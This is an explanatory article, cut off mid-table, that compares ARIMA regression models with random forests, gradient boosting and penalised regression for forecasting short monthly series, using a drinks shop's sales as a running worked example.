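# When linear ARIMA-family models beat random forests, gradient boosting and regularised regression for short-horizon forecasting

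## The forecasting task, the models and the error measures

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past values, often with help from other variables measured over the same period. Shops forecast sales, central banks forecast inflation, and hospitals forecast admissions. Many of the records they use are *low-frequency series*, which have one value per month, quarter or year, so a decade of data contains only 120 monthly or 40 quarterly values.

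For half a century the standard tool for such a record has been ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a family of linear models that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised in a 1970 textbook. More recently forecasters have also turned to general-purpose regression methods from machine learning, mainly random forests, gradient-boosted trees and penalised linear regression. These methods do very well on large tables of data. How well they do on a short series, such as one with sixty rows, depends on its exact length, whether it trends, how much forecasters know about the predictors' future values, how nonlinear the relations are, and whether there are similar series to learn from.

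### Sixty months of sales

For example, a shop that sells cold drinks has monthly sales, in crates, from January 2021 to December 2025. At the end of December 2025, the owner wants forecasts for January, February and March. Sales in month $t$ are $y_t$, with $t$ running from 1 to 60, and $\hat{y}_{60+h}$ is the forecast made at the end of month 60 for $h$ months ahead. The number $h$ is the *horizon*, which here is 1, 2 or 3.

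The owner's spreadsheet has two more columns, the price per crate and the average temperature. Both are *exogenous predictors*, variables that help to predict sales but come from outside the sales series. The owner can decide March's price today, but needs a forecast of March's temperature to use it as a predictor. R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*, the help page for a common forecasting function, specifies that a model with exogenous predictors needs their values for the test periods as well as the training periods.

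A *lag* is an earlier value of the series used to predict a later one. Last month's sales, $y_{t-1}$, are lag 1, and sales in the same month last year, $y_{t-12}$, are lag 12. The first twelve months have no lag 12, so a regression that uses it has 48 rows instead of 60.

Drinks sales probably have a *trend*, a long-run rise or fall such as growth every year, and *seasonality*, a pattern that repeats over a fixed period, such as a peak every July. Neither word has a precise formal definition (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*), but in practice each means some smoothed version of the series. A series with either one is not *stationary*, because strict stationarity means that the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever in time the run begins.

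The usual remedy for non-stationarity is *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change since the previous month, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, or since the same month a year earlier. A standard example is the random walk, $y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is pure noise. Its level can drift arbitrarily far from its starting value, but its differences are stationary.

### The four contenders

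ARIMA with exogenous predictors, often labelled ARIMAX, is a linear regression of sales on price and temperature whose errors follow an ARIMA model. The ARIMA part differences the regression errors if they drift, then predicts them from their own recent values and from recent forecast errors. On monthly data, the full model may have only five or six coefficients.

A random forest averages several hundred decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the rows by yes-or-no questions ("was lag 12 above 210 crates?") and predicts the average sales of the rows that end up in the same group. Each tree is trained on a different random resample of the rows and uses a random choice of columns at each split, so the trees' errors differ and partly cancel in the average.

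Gradient boosting also uses trees, but grows them one after another. Each new tree, usually a small one, fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the forecast is the sum of all the trees' predictions.

Penalised regression is linear regression fitted by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero (ridge), sets some exactly to zero (lasso), or does a mixture of both (elastic net). The owner can therefore include all twelve lags, both predictors and their lags without the fit becoming unstable.

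### Why "statistical versus machine learning" is a poor dividing line

People usually describe this comparison as one between statistics and machine learning. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) distinguished the two by linearity. Both kinds of method minimise a loss, typically the sum of squared errors, but machine-learning methods do so with non-linear algorithms and statistical methods with linear processes. Penalised regression doesn't fit this distinction, because comparisons commonly class it as machine learning even though its forecast is a weighted sum of lags and predictors, just as linear as an autoregression.

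Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for classifying forecasting methods*, criticised the division between statistical and machine-learning methods. They observed that in practice "statistical" has meant variants of ARIMA and of exponential smoothing (a method that forecasts from averages of past values, with older values counting for less), while "machine learning" has meant either everything else or just neural networks and random forests. Linearity does not separate the two groups, because exponential smoothing with a damped trend is non-linear and linear support vector regression, a standard machine-learning method, is linear. Makridakis and colleagues themselves call ARIMA the linear form of the multi-layer perceptron, the most popular neural network.

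Handling trends does not separate ARIMA from machine-learning models either. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers for claiming that ARIMA can handle non-stationary series and machine-learning models cannot. ARIMA does this only by differencing the series, and a forecaster can do the same before fitting a random forest.

Januschowski and colleagues prefer to classify methods by properties that affect the result, such as whether a model's parameters come from a single series (a *local* model) or from many series together (a *pooled* or global one), and how much structure the modeller assumes. Random forests and neural networks assume little and need a lot of data, while ARIMA models assume a lot, have few parameters, and need little data if the assumptions hold. Classifying methods by assumed structure reproduces the usual split between statistical and machine-learning methods, and the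 paper lists this among its "subjective" dimensions. It advises that flexible models suit large collections of series and structured models suit a small number of series, based on the writers' experience at Amazon rather than an experiment in the paper.

For the drinks shop, the models differ most importantly in whether the forecast is a linear function of its inputs and in how many parameters must be estimated from the data.

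| | Few parameters | Many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ARIMA with exogenous predictors | Penalised regression on many lags and predictors |
| Non-linear | Exponential smoothing with a damped trend | Random forest, gradient boosting |

A random forest is nonlinear and uses more inputs than ARIMA, so if ARIMA beats it, the result alone doesn't show which difference made the forest less accurate. Fitting a lasso, which is linear, to the same columns as the forest gives a rough clue. If the lasso does about as well as ARIMA, the number of inputs probably wasn't the problem, but if it also loses to ARIMA, the number of inputs probably was.

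### Overfitting, bias and variance

A model with many parameters can *overfit*, meaning that it fits accidents of the past along with the pattern. For example, a single decision tree can keep splitting until each of the 48 rows is in its own leaf. It then reproduces every past month perfectly, including the July when a street festival doubled sales, and it will forecast similarly high sales for a future month that resembles that July, even without a festival.

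The opposite failure is a model too rigid to follow the real pattern, such as a straight line through seasonal sales. Statisticians call the two sources of error variance and bias. *Bias* is how far off the forecasts would be on average if one could refit the model on many alternative five-year histories of the same shop. *Variance* is how much the forecasts would jump around from one history to the next. For squared errors the two add up exactly, together with noise that no model can remove:

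$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

On a short series, including a predictor with a small real effect can make forecasts worse. Suppose the unexplained noise in monthly sales has a standard deviation of 10 crates, and the owner fits an ordinary regression to 60 months. Estimating the coefficient of one more predictor, unrelated to the others, adds roughly $10^2/60 \approx 1.7$ to the expected squared error. Leaving it out adds the square of the number of crates by which its typical swing moves sales. Including it therefore makes the forecasts worse if that number is below $\sqrt{1.7} \approx 1.3$. With 600 months, the threshold would fall to about 0.4 crates.

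A misspecified model can therefore forecast better than the correct one, which Januschowski and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that a simpler model can be more accurate when there are too few data to estimate a complex true process. Penalised regression deliberately accepts some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance, while random forests reduce variance by averaging many trees.

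### Testing a forecast

Overfitting also means that a good fit to past data doesn't show that a model will forecast well, so forecasters fit the model on *training data* and score it on later *test data*. The owner might train on months 1 to 57 and forecast months 58 to 60. This is a fixed-origin evaluation, which yields a single error at each horizon. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

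*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the forecasting exercise with a growing training set. The first round trains the model on months 1 to 48 and forecasts months 49 to 51. The second adds month 49 to the training data and forecasts months 50 to 52, and so on until the forecasts reach month 60. This gives ten origins and ten errors at each of the three horizons, thirty in all. Thirty errors is still a small sample, and the forecast periods of neighbouring origins overlap, so a small gap between two models may be luck. There are significance tests for this.

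Rolling leaves the earliest fits with even less data than the final one. They have 48 months, or 36 rows after the first 12 are lost to lag 12. For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary cross-validation, which holds out randomly chosen rows from anywhere in the series. The method requires a series that is stationary, or has been made so, and a purely autoregressive model with no exogenous predictors and no correlation left in its errors. The drinks shop's model doesn't meet these conditions because it uses price and temperature as predictors.

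Under any testing scheme, the model must not use information from the test months. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrate the effect of such a leak on a simulated random walk. They decomposed the series into smoother components, forecast most of these with random forests and the remainder with ARIMA, and added the forecasts together. When they decomposed the whole series at once, including the test period, the root mean squared error (roughly the typical size of a miss) was 3.12. When they repeated the decomposition at each origin using only training data, it was 5.65. A *naive forecast*, which repeats the last observed value, had an error of 3.46, and no method without access to the test data can be expected to beat it on a random walk. The owner could make the same mistake by computing seasonal averages from all sixty months and then testing on the last twelve.

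The naive forecast is the baseline against which the other models are judged. Its seasonal version repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so the forecast for January 2026 is January 2025's sales. The naive forecast is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. On another simulated random walk, after proper differencing, Hewamalage and colleagues measured errors of 0.96 for the naive forecast, 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest. *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali, recommends using a simple baseline such as the historical average when a series is too short, noisy or irregular to model reliably.

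### Six ways to score the errors

Let $n$ be the number of forecasts scored, $T$ the number of training months and $m$ the season length, which is 12 for monthly data. The index $i$ runs over the scored forecasts.

The mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, in crates:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

The root mean squared error is also in crates, but squaring gives large misses extra weight:

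$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

The mean absolute percentage error is the average miss as a percentage of actual sales:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|}$$

The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the actual and the forecast instead:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|}$$

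The mean absolute scaled error compares the MAE with the average miss of a seasonal naive forecast over the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

The root mean squared scaled error does the same with squared errors:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \text{average of } (y_t - y_{t-m})^2 \text{ over months } m+1 \text{ to } T$$

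Say the shop sells 200, 180 and 220 crates in the first three months of 2026, and the forecasts were 190, 186 and 212. The misses are 10, 6 and 8 crates. That gives an MAE of 8, an RMSE of 8.2, a MAPE of 3.99% and an sMAPE of 4.04%. If the seasonal naive forecast missed by 16 crates on average over the training years, the MASE is 0.5. If its root mean squared miss was 20 crates, the RMSSE is 0.41.

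Percentage errors are easy to explain to a shop owner, but they fail when sales are zero. MAPE then divides by zero, and sMAPE is 200% whether the forecast was one crate or a thousand, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* shows. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) argued for scaled errors for this reason in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, which introduced MASE. One of their examples was the monthly sales of a lubricant, which included several zeros, so the measures then favoured for comparing series were infinite or undefined.

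Published MASE values are comparable only if they use the same $m$, because on a strongly seasonal series the choice can change the score considerably. Hyndman and Koehler scaled by the ordinary naive forecast, which is the formula above with $m = 1$, and *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) notes that the M5 forecasting competition used RMSSE in that form too. A MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean a method is poor. With the ordinary naive scaling, the denominator uses one-step errors, while the errors in the numerator may be for forecasts many steps ahead. *Error measures* cites a study with an average MASE of 1.38 on monthly data as an example of what competitive methods can score.

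The denominator of MASE and RMSSE is an estimate, and it is imprecise on short series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study, found that with 24 monthly observations, which leave twelve seasonal differences, the denominator varied between simulated series by about a third of its average size in one scenario, compared with 9% with 200 observations. Ratios between two models' errors on the same series varied much less, because both models share the denominator. For the same reason, on one series with one training period, MASE always ranks models as MAE does, and RMSSE always ranks them as RMSE does. MAE, RMSE and MAPE can still rank models differently, because a different forecast minimises each of them. The median of the possible outcomes minimises expected MAE, the mean minimises expected RMSE, and a value usually lower than either minimises expected MAPE.

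## How an ARIMA model with exogenous predictors makes a forecast

In an ARIMA model with exogenous predictors, the regression errors are the part of each month's sales that the predictors don't explain. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors in different months are unrelated, but in monthly sales they are usually related. If a shop sold more in November than you would expect from its prices and the weather, it will probably do so again in December, so November's error helps to forecast December's.

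### Two months by hand

Suppose the owner of the drinks shop discounts iced tea on some days each month and sets the number of days in advance. Let $y_t$ be the crates of iced tea sold in month $t$ and $x_t$ the number of discount days, and suppose the fitted model is

$$y_t = 20 + 3x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = 0.7\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is the regression error and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is *white noise*, a random amount that averages zero and is unrelated to anything earlier. Each month's error is 70% of the previous month's error plus new white noise.

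In December the shop had 8 discount days and sold 50 crates. The regression part is $20 + 3 \times 8 = 44$, so December's error was 6. The owner plans 9 discount days in both January and February, which makes the regression part 47 in each. The best forecast of future noise is zero, so the model predicts an error of $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$ for January and sales of $47 + 4.2 = 51.2$ crates. For February, the predicted error shrinks to $0.7 \times 4.2 = 2.94$, and the sales forecast is 49.94 crates.

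If the owner kept to 9 discount days, the error term would fall to 0.7 crates by June, and the forecast would be almost exactly the regression's 47. The ARIMA part of the model therefore matters most in the first few months.

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 crates, the model's 95% forecast interval is 51.2 ± 3.9 crates for January and 49.94 ± 4.8 for February. These intervals treat the future values of $x$ as certain, which is reasonable for discount days but not for temperature.

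### Differencing

The coefficient of 0.7 means that a surplus fades, but we would have no reason to expect that if iced tea had sold well in December because an office block had opened next door. The errors would then behave more like a random walk, whose best forecast is its last value, so the error term would stay at 6 and both forecasts would be 53.

ARIMA models represent this kind of persistence by differencing. Differencing the errors once is the same as differencing sales and every predictor:

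$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \beta_1 (x_t - x_{t-1}) + (\eta_t - \eta_{t-1})$$

The constant (20 in the example) cancels out. The model then forecasts changes, and adding them to the last observed value gives forecasts of sales.

The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman warns in *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) that skipping this step when the errors drift makes the estimated coefficients inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the true values as data accumulate, and can result in "spurious regression". For example, iced tea sales and the local rent index may both rise for five years for unrelated reasons, and a regression on their levels will find a strong link. A regression on their monthly changes tests whether sales grew faster in the months when rents did, and will probably find no link.

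Differencing also handles trends. If a series grows by 2 crates a month, its monthly differences vary around 2, and a model of those differences with a constant term adds 2 crates to the forecast for each further month. Its forecasts can therefore exceed every past value, which a decision tree trained on undifferenced sales cannot do.

For seasonal series, the forecaster can take the seasonal difference instead of the ordinary one or in addition to it. Taking both differences of 60 months of sales leaves 47 observations.

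### Autoregressive, moving-average and seasonal terms

After differencing, two kinds of term describe how the remaining errors depend on the past. An *autoregressive* (AR) term multiplies an earlier value of the series by a coefficient, such as the 0.7 above. A *moving-average* (MA) term multiplies an earlier noise value, which in practice is the amount by which an earlier one-month forecast missed. Suppose customers stock up in March and sales come in 10 crates above forecast. An MA coefficient of −0.4 then lowers April's forecast by 4 crates.

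Seasonal terms work the same way, but with a lag of one season, or $m$ periods. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, a seasonal AR term uses the value from twelve months ago, and a seasonal MA term uses the forecast error from that month.

To write all this in one line, statisticians use the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one period, so that $B\eta_t = \eta_{t-1}$ and $(1-B)\eta_t$ is the first difference. The equation for the errors is then

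$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^m)\,(1-B)^d\,(1-B^m)^D\,\eta_t = c + \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^m)\,\varepsilon_t$$

with $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$ and $\theta(B) = 1 + \theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q$. The capital letters stand for similar expressions with $P$ and $Q$ seasonal coefficients. The orders $d$ and $D$ count the ordinary and seasonal differences, and $c$ is an optional constant. The shorthand for the whole model is ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$. The errors in the iced tea example are ARIMA(1,0,0).

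### How one coefficient can stand for many lags

An ARIMA model can use the whole history of a series with very few coefficients. The simplest case is ARIMA(0,1,1), which has one difference and one MA term. Its forecast is the last value plus $\theta$ times the last miss:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T + \theta\,(y_T - \hat{y}_T)$$

Write $\theta = \alpha - 1$ and this becomes $\alpha y_T + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_T$, a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast. The previous forecast was itself such an average, and substituting backwards gives

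$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = \alpha y_T + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,y_{T-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,y_{T-2} + \dots$$

With $\theta = -0.6$, so that $\alpha = 0.4$, the weights are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.086 and so on. These are the weights of simple exponential smoothing. *ARIMA vs ETS*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, lists this equivalence and several others. A regression on twelve lags would have to estimate twelve coefficients to approximate the weights that follow here from $\theta$ alone. Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, argues that this one-parameter model is in many cases a better benchmark than the naive forecast.

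The same economy carries over to seasonal data. The "airline" model, which Box and Jenkins fitted to monthly counts of airline passengers, is ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$, with two coefficients, $\theta$ and $\Theta$. Its forecast for next month is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T + (y_{T-11} - y_{T-12}) + \theta\,\varepsilon_T + \Theta\,\varepsilon_{T-11} + \theta\Theta\,\varepsilon_{T-12}$$

To forecast January 2026, the model starts from December 2025 sales and adds the change from December to January a year earlier. Suppose the shop's total sales were 196 crates in December 2025, 195 in December 2024 and 190 in January 2025. The starting figure is $196 - 5 = 191$. The model then corrects for earlier forecast errors. Suppose $\theta = -0.4$ and $\Theta = -0.6$, and that sales were 10 crates above forecast in December 2025, 5 below in January 2025 and equal to the forecast in December 2024. The model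 subtracts 4 crates for the first error, because part of December's surplus was probably a fluke, and adds 3 for the second, because January 2025 was probably unusually poor. The forecast is $191 - 4 + 3 = 190$ crates.

### Estimating the coefficients

Given trial values for the coefficients, we can calculate the noise in each past month. Suppose the iced tea shop had 5 discount days in November and sold 45 crates. The regression part was 35 and the error was 10, so the model forecast an error of 7 for December. The actual error was 6, so December's noise was −1. Other trial values would give a different noise series.

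*Maximum likelihood* estimation chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For ARIMA models, these are very close to the values that minimise the sum of squared noise values, according to the textbook section *Estimation and order selection*. Software estimates the regression and ARIMA coefficients together.

An ordinary regression that ignores the pattern in its errors minimises the sum of squared $\eta$ instead of squared $\varepsilon$. The coefficients are then no longer the best available, and the significance tests are wrong, usually making predictors look more important than they are (*Estimation*, in the same textbook). On a short series, this can lead a forecaster to keep predictors that add only noise.

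### Choosing the orders

The model needs values for $p$, $d$, $q$, $P$, $D$ and $Q$. Forecasters used to choose them by studying plots, a process with a reputation for being subjective. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) described an algorithm that chooses the values without a human.

The algorithm first chooses how many differences to take. It applies the KPSS test, whose starting assumption is that the series is stationary, and if the test rejects that assumption, it differences the series and tests again. Hyndman and Khandakar chose this test because the more familiar ones start from the opposite assumption and so tend to lead to too many differences, which they believed harms forecasts and widens the intervals. For the seasonal difference, they used a separate test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. According to its current manual, their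 successor software, *fable* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2026), instead uses a measure of how strong the seasonality is.

For the remaining orders the algorithm compares models by an information criterion, which rewards a good fit and charges for each parameter. The 2008 version used the AIC, and *fable* by default uses the AICc, a version corrected for small samples:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$$

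$L$ is the maximised likelihood, $K$ the number of estimated parameters (including the noise variance) and $n$ the number of observations left after differencing. A lower AICc is better. Hyndman and Khandakar's software fitted an ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant to 55 years of US electricity generation, so $K = 6$ and $n = 54$. The AICc was 580.5, the sum of 566.7 from the likelihood term $-2\log L$, 12 from the ordinary penalty $2K$ and 1.8 from the small-sample correction.

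The AICc penalty for an extra coefficient is much harder to offset on a short series. With the shop's 47 differenced months, adding a third coefficient to the airline model lowers the AICc only if it cuts the noise variance by about 5%. With 600 months, a cut of about a third of 1% would be enough. The AICc therefore tends to pick very simple models when data are scarce, as the textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* explains.

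The criterion can't be used to choose the differencing, because models with different $d$ or $D$ have likelihoods computed on different data. With those fixed, allowing up to 3 for $p$ and $q$ and up to 1 for $P$ and $Q$ leaves 64 combinations, or 128 counting the choice of a constant, so the algorithm searches step by step. It fits four starting models, which include the airline form if the series needed one ordinary and one seasonal difference. It then tries up to 17 close variations of the best one, such as one more or one fewer AR term, moves to any that lowers the criterion, and repeats until none does.

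The search selects only the error model, so the forecaster has to choose the predictors. One way to choose them is to repeat the whole procedure for every subset and keep the one with the lowest AICc. With price and temperature there are four subsets to compare, but with twenty predictors there are more than a million.

When many models are compared on a short series, the one selected may have scored best by chance. Hyndman and Khandakar mention that exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA on the seasonal series of the M3 forecasting competition, despite offering fewer models to choose from, and that Hyndman has speculated that ARIMA's larger choice of models was the reason. ARIMA did better on the annual series. The OTexts section gives a small example of the same problem, with both kinds of model fitted to 80 quarters of cement production. The ARIMA model had six coefficients and fitted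 the training data slightly better, with an RMSE of 0.100 against 0.102, but over the next 25 quarters its RMSE was 0.200 and exponential smoothing's was 0.184. This example illustrates the risk, but one series with one split can't show how large the risk is in general.

### Regression with ARIMA errors is not the same as ARIMAX

People often call the model in this section ARIMAX, but the name properly belongs to a different equation, which puts last month's sales beside the predictor:

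$$y_t = c + \beta x_t + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The two look alike but differ in what happens after $x$ changes. With $\beta = 3$ and $\phi = 0.7$ again, setting $c = -10.8$ means that 8 discount days a month still settle at 44 crates. The January forecast, after 50 crates in December, is $-10.8 + 27 + 35 = 51.2$, the same as before. But February's is $-10.8 + 27 + 35.84 = 52.04$ instead of 49.94, because the extra discount day raised January's sales by 3 and, in this model, 70% of that increase carries over into February.

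In the regression with ARIMA errors, one more discount day every month raises monthly sales by 3 crates, which is what most people would take the coefficient to mean. In the ARIMAX equation, the same change raises sales by 3 crates in the first month, 5.1 in the second, and eventually $3/(1-0.7) = 10$ a month. Hyndman notes that $\beta$ in the ARIMAX equation can only be interpreted conditional on earlier values of $y$, which he calls "hardly intuitive".

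Rewriting the regression with ARIMA errors in terms of lagged sales shows where the two part:

$$y_t = 6 + 3x_t - 2.1x_{t-1} + 0.7y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The term $-2.1x_{t-1}$ removes the carry-over of last month's discounts, and the ARIMAX equation lacks it.

Hyndman prefers regression with ARIMA errors because it is easier to interpret, and he sees little difference in forecasting ability between the two models. The gap between 52.04 and 49.94 is compatible with this view because it comes from using the same coefficients in both models, whereas each would get its own coefficients when fitted to real data.

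ARIMAX and regression with ARIMA errors are both special cases of the *transfer function* models in Box and Jenkins's book, which let a predictor's effect build up or fade at its own rate. A discount might raise sales by 3 crates this month, 1.5 the next and 0.75 the month after, a pattern that two coefficients can describe. In ARIMAX, the effect of $x$ must fade at the same rate as the effect of noise. Regression with ARIMA errors limits the effect to the same period, unless the forecaster adds lags of $x$ as extra predictors.

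Function names in software don't reliably show which model is being fitted. The R function `arimax` fits transfer functions, not the ARIMAX equation, while `fable`'s `ARIMA` function fits a regression with ARIMA errors if the user supplies predictors. R-bloggers' *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) reported that the confusion persisted fourteen years after Hyndman's post.

### Where the model breaks down

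The model assumes that the same coefficients hold throughout the record, and a *structural break* violates this assumption. If a rival opens across the street and the shop permanently loses 40 crates a month, an ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\alpha = 0.4$ misses by 40 crates in the first month, 24 in the second and 14.4 in the third as it adjusts to the new level. If the break instead changes a coefficient, for example because customers start to care more about discounts, the model doesn't adjust, and its estimate is a blend of the old and new values. The owner can add a predictor that is 0 before the rival arrived and 1 afterwards, but only after noticing the break.

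An *outlier* distorts the forecasts for later months. If a street festival adds 100 crates in July, the airline model with the coefficients above will forecast about 60 crates too many for August and about 40 too many for the next July. Here too, a predictor marking the festival month fixes the problem.

Thresholds and interactions are harder for the model to capture, because its regression part is linear. Suppose sales don't respond to temperature below 20 degrees and rise by 6 crates for each degree above it. If the months are spread evenly between 10 and 30 degrees, the best straight line has a slope of 3, and its predictions are 15 crates too low at 10 and 30 degrees and 15 too high at 20. The owner can fix this by adding a column for "degrees above 20", and can add a column for price times temperature if discounts work better in hot weather. But the owner has to think of these columns,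 and ten predictors have 45 possible pairs.

ARIMA models also assume that the noise has a constant variance. If a series fluctuates more as its level rises, forecasters usually model its logarithm, as Hyndman and Khandakar did for monthly visitors to Australia.

An ARIMA model can represent a long seasonal cycle, but the data often contain too few repeats to estimate it well. Five years of monthly sales contain only four January-to-January changes, so the estimate of the seasonal coefficient is unreliable. Ten years of data on a business that follows a four-year election cycle cover that cycle only two and a half times. *fable* fits a seasonal model only if the data cover at least two full seasons, and otherwise fits a non-seasonal one.

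The mismatch between the model and reality starts to show at around 200 observations, according to the textbook section *Forecasting very long time series*. Below that, a linear model is often a good enough approximation, though there are exceptions to this rule of thumb. In *Granular Framework for Construction Material Price Forecasting*, Lyu, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked with 78 quarterly values per series and found that a recurrent neural network had errors up to 59% lower than ARIMA's. They attribute the weakness of standard time-series models to nonlinear responses, structural breaks and large numbers of predictors. The 59% is the largest improvement they report for their demonstration category, wood, plastics and composites. Because it comes from a neural network, it is weak evidence of how a random forest would have done on the same prices.

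## How tree ensembles and penalised regression make a forecast

An ARIMA model works on a series in time order, whereas random forests, gradient boosting and penalised regression work on a table in which each row is a separate case and the order of the rows doesn't matter. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which forecasts geomagnetic activity with boosted trees, points out that the forecaster therefore has to put any information about the sequence into the columns.

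### From a series to a table

Each month becomes one row. One column holds that month's sales, the *target*, and the others hold whatever the owner of the drinks shop wants to predict it from. Three of the shop's rows might look like this:

| Month | Lag 1 | Lag 12 | Price | Temperature | Sales (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 195 | 184 | 12 | 4° | 190 |
| December 2025 | 205 | 195 | 12 | 6° | 196 |
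| January 2026 | 196 | 190 | 12 | needs a forecast | ? |

The owner fits a model to the 48 complete rows and then applies it to the January 2026 row.

The choice of columns matters a lot. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, use an artificial quarterly series that is 5 in the first three quarters of every year and 10 in the fourth. If lag 1 is the only column, a value of 5 can precede either a 5 or a 10, and a tree has to give both cases the same forecast. With lag 4 as a column, the forecasts are perfect. In their test on 24,000 real quarterly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, the average MASE of a single tree fell from 1.582 with lag 1 alone to 1.344 with lags 1 to 4.

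A tree can group the Julys together using a single column for the calendar month. A linear model needs eleven columns of zeros and ones to do this, because a single column with the months numbered 1 to 12 would make December's effect twelve times January's.

A column for the year does not let tree models capture growth. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which uses boosted trees on hard-drive records, explains that every future year falls into the same leaf as the last training years.

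### How a tree, a forest and a boosted model produce a number

To grow a regression tree, the algorithm tries every column and every cut-off, then splits the data using the combination that most reduces the squared errors around the group averages. It repeats the search inside each new group. The final groups are called *leaves*, and the average target in each leaf is the forecast for any row that falls there.

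Another artificial series from Martínez and Frías has 20 quarterly values that cycle through roughly 10, 20, 5 and 15. Their tree uses only lag 1 and has four leaves:

| Lag 1 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| below 7.5 | 15 |
| 7.5 to 13 | 20 |
| 13 to 17 | 10 |
| 17 or more | 4.9 |

The last value is about 15, so the forecast for the next quarter is 10.

On short series, the rule for when to stop splitting can determine the forecast. By default, the tree software that Martínez and Frías use does not split a group of fewer than 20 rows. They fitted a tree to the series 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 with three lags, which leaves seven rows, so the tree made no splits and forecast 7, the average of the seven targets, for each of the next four values.

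For each tree in a random forest, the software draws 48 rows at random from the shop's 48, with replacement, so some months appear more than once and others not at all. If three of the trees forecast 188, 193 and 195 crates for January, their average is 192. One can also write the forest's forecast as a weighted average of past sales:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t\, y_t, \qquad w_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

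The weight $w_t$ is large if month $t$ often shares a leaf with the new row.

A boosted model's forecast is a constant, such as average sales, plus a scaled sum of its trees:

$$F_M(x) = \bar{y} + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)$$

Each tree $f_m$ fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the learning rate $\nu$ scales down its contribution. Suppose average sales are 210 crates, January sales average 190, and each tree puts the Januaries in a leaf of their own. With $\nu = 0.1$, the January forecast falls from 210 to 208 after one tree, 206.2 after two and 192.4 after 20. After a few hundred trees it would be almost exactly 190, but by then the trees would also have fitted much of the noise in other months.

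The number of trees therefore needs tuning. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation* describes a common procedure, which is to hold out the latest part of the training data, stop adding trees when accuracy on that part stops improving, and then refit to all the data with that number of trees. For the drinks shop, holding out the last year would leave 36 rows to fit and 12 to decide when to stop. Martínez and Frías left boosting out of their study because it needs precise tuning, and they warn that a short series may not have enough data for this. The default settings can also be too restrictive. LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, requires 20 rows in each leaf by default, so its trees can't have more than two leaves with only 48 rows.

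### How penalised regression produces a number

Penalised regression chooses the weights $\beta_j$ of its columns to minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(y_t - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \Big[(1-w)\sum_j \beta_j^2 + w \sum_j |\beta_j|\Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ sets its type. Ridge has $w = 0$, lasso has $w = 1$, and the elastic net lies in between. The constant $\beta_0$ is not penalised. Forecasters normally put the columns on a common scale first, so that the penalty doesn't depend on their units.

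If the scaled columns are uncorrelated, each has sum of squares $S$, and $\lambda = 0.2S$, then ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by 1.2. Lasso moves each coefficient 0.1 towards zero, and sets it to zero if it is already within 0.1.

| Ordinary regression | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |

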